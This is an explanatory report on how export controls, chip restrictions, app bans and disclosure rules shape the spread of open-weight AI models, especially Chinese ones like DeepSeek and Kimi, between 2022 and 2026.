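# How geopolitics is dividing the supply of open-weight AI models

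## What an open-weight model is and where governments can control it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, under a licence that may set conditions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service or through hosts the owner has licensed. The leading American systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. The most used open-weight models are largely Chinese. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a paper from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen series as leading worldwide adoption.

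Between 2022 and December 2026, governments in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere restricted chip sales, banned apps, drafted export rules and paid for domestic replacements to influence who could train, publish, download or build on open-weight models. How far each measure reaches depends on what the model file contains and who handles it between the developer and the end user.

### Weights, services and source code

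To train a language model, a developer runs a very large amount of text through a program and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the program predicts the text well. When someone later asks the model a question, a computer converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into words. This second stage is called inference.

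The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, outsiders have no access. At the next levels, they can use a model inside a finished application, such as the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. Some owners also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. All of these levels count as closed. The open levels begin with models whose weights outsiders can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the most open level, the developer releases the weights, code and training data with no restrictions on use.

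"Open source" properly describes only the most open models, though officials and companies often use it for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

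Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, does not meet that standard. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists final weights under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, but no training code and no weights from the earlier stage of training. Someone with the Kimi file can therefore run the model, copy it and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

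### One model's path from developer to product

Kimi K2.5 is a good example to follow because its route into an American product is unusually well documented. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *FW Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot made it by further training its own earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text or images. A model that a developer starts from in this way is called a base model, and a model made by altering another's weights is called a derivative.

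Developers can also borrow from a model without seeing its weights, by training their own model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, is a matter of dispute between American and Chinese companies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies, defended distillation as common and legitimate and asked lawmakers to distinguish it from unlawful extraction.

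Moonshot AI then put the weights on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts more than two million models there. The page for Moonshot's *Kimi-K2.5* gives a few lines of code that download and start the model.

Running Kimi K2.5 takes a large computer because its roughly one trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. Other groups have therefore made compressed versions, mostly by rounding the weights so that each takes less space. The smallest versions in Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF* still need at least 240 gigabytes of memory, and Unsloth recommends one that needs more than 380 for the best results. A volunteer group converted the model for Apple's computers, and people downloaded that copy, mlx-community's *Kimi K2.5*, 172,096 times in one month. The model now exists in several forms,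 under accounts that Moonshot does not run.

Few offices own a computer of that size, so many customers go to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. The American provider Fireworks AI runs Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft offers the Fireworks version to its cloud customers, warning them that it shares their data with Fireworks. Fireworks answers the requests on its own machines, without using Moonshot's servers.

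In the last step, a company sells a product built on the model under a different name. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding tool, launched its own model, Composer 2. Moonshot said in a public reply to reports about the model, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Cursor accessed through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor had not told its users, and the connection came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model.

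Provenance is the record of which models and data went into a product, and for most models that record is thin. Links can be traced where developers name the model in their code, and *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) matched 6,999 Hugging Face models to 136,375 entries on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. But *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and that AI-specific licence terms are carried over in only 4.2% of moves from a model into an application. Two standard file formats could record the whole chain, but no tool fills them in automatically.

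### Why local use keeps data at home, and why nobody can recall a file

A customer who uses a model through an API sends every request to the servers of the company that runs it. That company can read the text, store it, refuse it, charge for it or close the account. A customer with a downloaded copy sends the company nothing, because the model runs entirely on the customer's own machine. Moonshot distributes Kimi K2.5 in a format that holds only numbers, so the files cannot open a connection to Beijing or anywhere else.

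The software used to run a model's weights can send data to the developer. Moonshot's loading instructions, for example, turn on a setting that lets code shipped with the model run on the user's computer. CSIRT-MU's *Warning* about DeepSeek, from the security team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, notes that even a local installation can send web requests, and so leak data, unless the administrator restricts its outside communication. If the user loads the weights with code that someone has inspected and blocks the machine's internet access, no data reaches the developer. These precautions don't ensure that the model's answers are sound, because whatever the developer trained into the model stays there on any server.

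The same independence makes release irreversible. Hosting sites can delete a model, and the International AI Safety Report counts deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cited the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent. BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so there is no central server for a court or ministry to shut down. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that the developer also cannot see how people use the model, while closed providers can at least in theory watch for dangerous use.

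### Control points along the path

A government can still act at many places before, around and after the file. The table follows the path in order.

| Step | Control point | What a government can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips | Require licences for exports of advanced chips | Models that developers have already trained |
| Release | Developer's right to publish | Require approval before a developer at home releases weights | Files already public; developers abroad |
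| Developer's own service | App or API | Block it at home, or license foreign access to it | The same weights on other servers |
| Distribution | Hosting site | Order a site to remove a model, or make the site liable for it | Private copies, foreign sites, file-sharing networks |
| Running and adapting | Company using the model | Forbid or penalise use of named models, including by inference providers | Users abroad; derivatives of unrecorded origin |
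| Sale to the state | Public purchasing | Keep named products out of government offices | Private buyers |
| Finished product | Disclosure of provenance | Make companies name the models they build on | Use by companies willing to disclose it |

Chip controls act at the earliest stage and take effect most slowly. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in *Two Loops* (2026) that American limits on advanced chips constrain China "to some extent", and that China has organised its AI effort around open development and rapid deployment. An August 2026 article in Just Security goes further, arguing that such controls still impose costs and delays in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open releases spread the work across every continent.

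Controlling publication is potentially the strongest measure because it takes effect before any copies exist, but a government can control only its own developers this way. Beijing has not settled how to use this power. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping called in a July 2026 speech for both encouraging open source and ensuring security and controllability. Chinese regulation of generative AI also commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. In the United States, the Constitution may limit control over publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech safeguards regardless.

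American officials can also use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The list governs what Americans send to a listed company, but does not by itself stop them from downloading models the company releases. The Chinese developer Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, is on the list, and in June 2026 it released its GLM-5.2 model under an MIT licence, which lets any business run it on its own hardware.

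Hosted models raise a different legal problem, because export law developed around goods and technical information that cross a border, while a foreign API customer receives only the model's answers. According to a June 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, it is "far from clear" that remote use of a model counts as an export. In practice, a control on a hosted model still takes effect immediately, because the company that runs the service can shut off access.

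People disagree most about whether governments should control hosting sites. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* presents the case for control, which is that safety reviews have no force unless the state can restrict models that fail them. It also reports the usual objection, from the journalist Tony Peng, that weights spread worldwide within minutes and an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. This objection is serious if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from criminals. It is much weaker if the aim is to make American companies less reliant on Chinese models, because those companies are the ones the rule is meant to restrict. Sharma (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that by September 2026 Washington was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

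Public purchasing is the easiest control to impose, since a government is only deciding what its own staff may use. In July 2025 the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek's products from state administration, according to News4JAX's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025). The national cybersecurity agency's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* exempts the company's downloadable models if an office runs them locally without any connection to DeepSeek's servers. The agency, NÚKIB, mainly objected to poor protection of data in transit, the kinds of data the products collect, and DeepSeek's full subjection to Chinese law. The exemption follows from these reasons, since an isolated copy removes the first two concerns and most of the third.

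Rules for private companies are hard to enforce because few records show which models they use. A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone carriers later had to remove. It found the models harder to trace, because a developer can download one once, rename it and build it into other products. Payment records don't reveal their use either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer.

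Disclosure is meant to fill that gap. In November 2026 ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. One such company is Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. The officials hoped to discourage use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. However, a company that buys a renamed derivative of a Chinese model from a supplier may not know its origin, and so could not disclose it.

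### What a user still needs from the developer

A company that downloads a model gets one version of it, permanently. Three things stay with the developer.

When the owner of a closed model finds a flaw, it can correct the service for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected file but cannot make anyone install it, and companies that have built on the old file inherit its flaws. Users can repair some flaws themselves by fine-tuning.

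New versions are harder to replace. The International AI Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few users could afford to develop a successor. When the maker of ordinary open-source software loses interest in it, other programmers can continue developing it from the source code. Holders of the Kimi file have only the finished weights to work from, without Moonshot's data or training code.

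A usable licence matters most to large companies, which have lawyers and can be sued. The House committees found that some newer Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that releases one model under a generous licence may set stricter terms for the next.

These needs produce three kinds of dependence, and a government or supplier can exploit each of them at a different speed.

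Customers who rely on a model run as a service can lose access to it in an evening. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

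A supplier cannot shut off a model that a user has already downloaded. Two days after the American directive, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can turn that model off. The city still depends on the quality of a file it did not make, and on its own ability to replace that file if a serious fault or a legal ban makes it unusable. Replacement can be slow. DoorDash put the time needed to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system at six months. Rio's model also shows why people disagree about what counts as a domestic model, meaning one developed under the control of the country that uses it. The city controls its version, but the base came from China, and governments do not agree on how much foreign material a domestic model may contain.

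Dependence on future releases is the least visible of the three, because existing models keep working when the supply stops. China's commerce and science ministries already keep a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue). In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that CNAS read as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. A foreign company that runs Kimi K2.5 would keep it under any such rule, but might never receive a successor.

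The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically are only swapping one dependency for another. They do become dependent on Chinese developers, but a cutoff would be less urgent than losing an American service, which a customer would have to replace immediately. A customer that stops getting new Chinese releases can keep using the model it has, and has some months to find another supplier before its competitors are using much better models.

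## 2022 to 2024: chip controls, blocked services and the exemption for published weights

The first American rule to affect the supply of open-weight models restricted hardware. On October 7, 2022, less than two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them to China. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates the military reasons for the rule. Officials expected Chinese forces and intelligence services to use the chips for weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. The rule also affected commercial developers, who train language models on the same chips.

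### How the chip rules work

BIS sorts chips by total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at high speed, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

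BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and added a measure called performance density, which divides processing performance by the chip's area, to stop sellers avoiding the limit by supplying several small chips instead of one large one. It also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a processing performance of 2,368, just below the next licensing band at 2,400. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

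Washington has also loosened its chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip that far exceeds the export limits. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued against such sales. It calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

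A shortage of chips affects training and hosting differently. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months, so a developer short of chips trains a smaller model or takes longer. Hosting uses chips for every request, so a shortage means slow service, rationing or higher prices. DeepSeek faced a hosting shortage with V4, which it released in April 2026. It warned that capacity would be limited until Huawei's next chips arrived in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. V4-Pro, the larger version, cost $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic, and DeepSeek told customers to expect a further price cut once Huawei made more chips, Fortune (2026) reported.

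A developer in this position can partly avoid the problem by publishing its weights. Inference providers outside China can then run the model on Nvidia chips, as Fireworks does with Kimi K2.5, so American chip rules do not limit how many people outside China can use it. The developer earns little or nothing from those requests unless it has a commercial agreement with the provider.

### The computing gap in late 2026

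Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, so researchers estimate it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, calculated from their cooling capacity how much power the computers inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for Horinger.

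In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is currently the main constraint, but projections by the research group Epoch AI suggest that smuggling would not close the gap. It projected that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about 11% of its computing power.

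The estimated gap in AI computing power between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, probably because Chinese companies also hold Nvidia chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimated that the United States had nine times China's AI computing power. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put the ratio at about seven and estimated that American models led by six to nine months.

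Chinese developers also rent computing capacity. Chip licences apply to the physical chip, so a Chinese developer can send its training work to a foreign-owned data centre in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on South China Morning Post coverage, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, some twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories moved against rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation at the same time, according to the technology commentator Parekh in *AI* (2026).

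The chip controls have clearly reduced Chinese developers' computing capacity. They have had much less effect on who leads in open-weight models, because Chinese developers lead in adoption with a fraction of the computing power. A developer can partly make up for a shortage by training more efficiently, distilling stronger models or renting computing power abroad. A model that trails the best American system by some months may also still be the best one available to download.

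### Chinese models on Huawei chips

Huawei worked with DeepSeek before the release of DeepSeek V4 to adapt its whole line of Ascend server systems to run the model. Running a finished model is easier for Chinese hardware than training one, and the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. Huawei said its processors had played some part in training V4, but the share is unknown, according to Quartz (2026).

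Huawei has since done more of the training itself. Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training adjusts a model after the main training run, for instance to follow instructions better, and usually needs far less computing. The result shows that Ascend chips can handle training work on a very large model, but not that Huawei could have trained the model from scratch.

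Software is another obstacle. Programmers write most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Epoch AI found the Chinese equivalents unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for several years, and to use domestic chips, at extra cost, when they could not get Western ones.

### Governments and companies divide the services

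While Washington was restricting hardware, Beijing decided which AI services the Chinese public could use. In July 2023, seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. A service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and its output must uphold "core socialist values". Regulators can block foreign services that break the rules.

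The measures do not ban foreign models by name, but registration suited companies under Chinese jurisdiction that were willing to filter their output as the authorities required. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company offering a public service built on someone else's base model was to use one that the authorities had registered. A Chinese start-up therefore could not simply build a chatbot on Meta's Llama and launch it to the public.

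The measures do not cover companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore download, study and fine-tune a foreign model for its own purposes without registering anything.

OpenAI had never officially offered its models in mainland China, but Chinese developers reached its API through servers elsewhere. In June 2024 it wrote to them that it would block traffic from unsupported countries from July 9. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free usage and help in moving software to their own models. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese business customers through its Azure cloud, so the block affected small developers most.

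### A Chinese military model built on Llama

OpenAI could cut off Chinese developers because their requests had to reach its servers, but Meta could not cut off anyone who had downloaded Llama's weights. Meta gave the first version to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the weights on BitTorrent. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Developers in many countries adopted it, including a group at the Tokyo Institute of Technology that trained it further on Japanese text. By the end of 2024 Meta counted more than 85,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face.

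Chinese developers also used Llama, and the best-documented case is military. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a June paper in which six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, described a model named ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised but could not stop it.

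The ChatBIT case shows that Chinese institutions with a reason to avoid American technology found a free American model worth using, and that neither the chip rules nor Meta's licence prevented them from using it. ChatBIT was a small model trained on little data, and the paper is not evidence that the army put it into service. One case also cannot show how far Chinese industry as a whole relied on Llama, because developers often did not declare their base models.

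### Why American export rules do not cover published weights

Meta had not needed an export licence to release Llama. The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to "published" technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on a public website. In August 2026 the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the definition, contained two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a firearm or its frame.

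AI weights are not among the exceptions, so a company on the Entity List can download a published American model like anyone else. There is some room for argument about whether weights count as published if their licence sets conditions. Llama's licence restricts certain uses and requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission, but it lets users pass copies on, which is what the definition of "published" concerns.

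The firearm exception, which dates from 2020, could serve as a precedent for controlling weights. Commerce wrote it for files that can do harm as soon as a machine loads them, and an official could describe the weights of a dangerous model in the same way. But an exception for weights would face free-speech objections in court.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required the government to consider whether to restrict open weights. The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), weighed three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time. Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond that from closed models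 and other existing tools. NTIA also kept open the option of restricting some future models.

NTIA acknowledged that this approach might respond too late. Evidence that a model is dangerous might arrive only after its developer, or someone else, has released a model with the same abilities. Published weights cannot be recalled, so monitoring works only if tests before release, or tests of closed models that are ahead of the open ones, give enough warning.

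### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion rule, which put model weights under export control for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need almost four months to reach that total at full speed. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the rated speed.

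BIS used the amount of computing as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It set the line at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with less were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have had no effect. Above the line, its default was to refuse a licence, except for companies from 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany. It also claimed authority over foreign closed models trained on chips made with American technology. Customers abroad could still use the strongest models through an API, because BIS was trying to control who could obtain the weights themselves.

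Published weights stayed exempt from the controls at any size. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models, such as translation software for small companies and independent safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. To protect people who adapt open models, BIS controlled the result only if they added more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

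A further exemption removed the licence requirement for closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. Each stronger open release, whether American or Chinese, would therefore have freed more closed models from licensing.

The weight controls never took practical effect. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The tiers came mainly from the rule's other half, which limited how many chips each country could buy, and the announcement gave no separate reason for dropping the weight controls. BIS told its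 staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but set no date for either, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted.

That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the new policy as the opposite of the old one. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) quotes him as saying that a year earlier Washington had been "debating a ban on open weight models". There was such a debate, but the Biden administration decided against restricting open-weight models in both the NTIA report and the Diffusion rule.

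### Whether controls would only move releases abroad

The usual argument against controlling open weights is that users would download an equally good foreign model, leaving the United States with less influence and no more safety. BIS relied on a version of this argument when it exempted models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The argument holds only if foreign developers can make an equivalent model and their governments let them publish it.

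In January 2025 BIS doubted that foreign developers could train models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations without American technology. There is much less reason to doubt it now. At full rated speed, a site with Horinger's capacity could perform that many operations in about two weeks, or in six weeks at a third of that speed. A training run would take longer because Huawei's customers share the site and Huawei's software is harder to work with, but China could reach the total even without rented chips.

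In a more recent case, Lawfare described Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2, a day after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, as the market's reply. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the order cannot have caused the release. But the timing does show that customers who had lost a closed American service could already download a Chinese model, though not necessarily one of equal quality.

The argument looks weaker over a longer period. The United States has never restricted the publication of weights, yet Chinese models became the most used open-weight models. Such controls therefore cannot explain the shift, and dropping the idea of them did not prevent it. An American licensing rule would probably have sped up the shift by holding back the companies that compete with Chinese developers for the same users.

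If Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, American controls on the most capable weights might still keep a dangerous ability out of published weights for about that long. That could give software companies enough time to fix the flaws that a model skilled at hacking would find, but it would not keep the ability from a rival state permanently. The length of the delay would also depend on Beijing. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules of October 2026 set a licensing threshold for Chinese models at the same 10²⁶ operations.

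## January to August 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the first bans

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the weights of its R1 model. Within three weeks, authorities on four continents had restricted DeepSeek's app, while American cloud companies were offering the model itself.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach in September 2024 with o1, a closed model that hid most of those steps from users, while R1 showed them. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored close to o1, with 79.8% against 79.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students and 71.5% against 75.7% on graduate-level science questions.

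*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model. The company started with V3, its general-purpose model from December 2024, and had it attempt many problems whose answers a program could check. It then adjusted the weights to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It trained the model on the best resulting answers together with ordinary writing tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

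DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed developers to train other models on R1's outputs, which OpenAI forbids when the result would compete with its own products. R1 has 671 billion weights, too many for an ordinary office computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 examples generated by R1. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, from the American company Meta, so the Chinese release that alarmed Washington was partly built on American models.

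R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens through DeepSeek's API, while o1 cost $60. OpenAI narrowed the difference on January 31 with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost $4.40. By then DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia had also lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, as investors doubted that AI companies would need so many chips.

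### What the $5.6 million covered

Those doubts came largely from a cost figure that many people misread. In its report on V3, the base model for R1, DeepSeek calculated that training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers one successful training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, and also salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek put R1's additional training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025.

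The fair comparison is with the final training run of a similar American model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. On his account, DeepSeek's cost was at best in line with the usual fall in training costs, rather than a hundredth of the normal price. Amodei runs a competitor and argued in the same essay for tighter chip controls, but even by his figures DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than Anthropic's.

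DeepSeek disclosed much less about its data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, says the company acknowledged using synthetic data, or text generated by models, to get from V3 to R1. DeepSeek did not fully explain where the data for that step came from. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. To whatever extent that happened, OpenAI paid part of the cost of R1's abilities, and that part does not appear in DeepSeek's accounts.

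### Italy and Taiwan

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On January 28 it asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), did not apply to it.

When the Garante checked on January 30, the app was gone from both stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in, according to its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so the Garante concluded that it applied to DeepSeek. The Garante found that the privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a proper legal basis for each use of data, that the company had appointed no representative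 in the EU, and that it kept users' data in China without the required safeguards. It also counted DeepSeek's vague reply as a failure to cooperate.

The order required DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy or face fines and criminal penalties. In its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the company's answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced an investigation. The order has no end date. It is weak because it binds only DeepSeek, which denied being subject to Italian regulators, and does not direct Italian internet providers to block the website.

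Taiwan followed on January 31, when its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, under existing rules on products that endanger national information security. The ministry cited the risk that data would leak or be sent to China. Private citizens could still use the app.

### Australia and the American states

On February 4 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to block DeepSeek's products, applications and web services on all government systems and devices, and to remove any they found. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, said they posed "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025). The department acted under the Protective Security Policy Framework, which lets the secretary give binding instructions to the heads of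 government bodies. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* still listed the ban in 2026, along with similar directions on TikTok and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

Australian states then wrote their own versions, with an exemption for locally run models that the federal summary leaves out. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* exempts open-source models that an agency runs locally on a government system, provided that anyone can inspect the whole codebase and the agency takes suitable precautions. Staff may use DeepSeek's own app only for law enforcement or regulatory work, on a separate device with no access to official information. South Australia's ruling has the same exemption and does not apply to personal devices.

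At about the same time, American governors banned DeepSeek from state devices, in Texas on January 31, New York on February 10 and Virginia on February 11. Virginia's order also bans the app on state networks, including for visitors. The reasons for the order included possible access by the Chinese government and studies that had found the app sending data without encryption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. As of February 18, legislators in Georgia and Kansas were considering bills to keep other Chinese models off state devices too, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

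Federal agencies had no common rule on DeepSeek in early 2025. The Navy told its personnel not to use it, and NASA blocked it on agency devices. Members of Congress proposed extending these bans to the whole executive branch. The Senate version, reproduced in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covered the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service provided by High-Flyer or a company it owns, so it would not apply to a copy of R1 on an American company's servers.

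### South Korea negotiates a suspension

South Korean ministries, including defence and foreign affairs, blocked DeepSeek on their work computers in early February. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the public app was sending data to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Because the regulator judged that DeepSeek would need considerable time to comply with Korean law, it recommended suspending the app, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores on the evening of February 15. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

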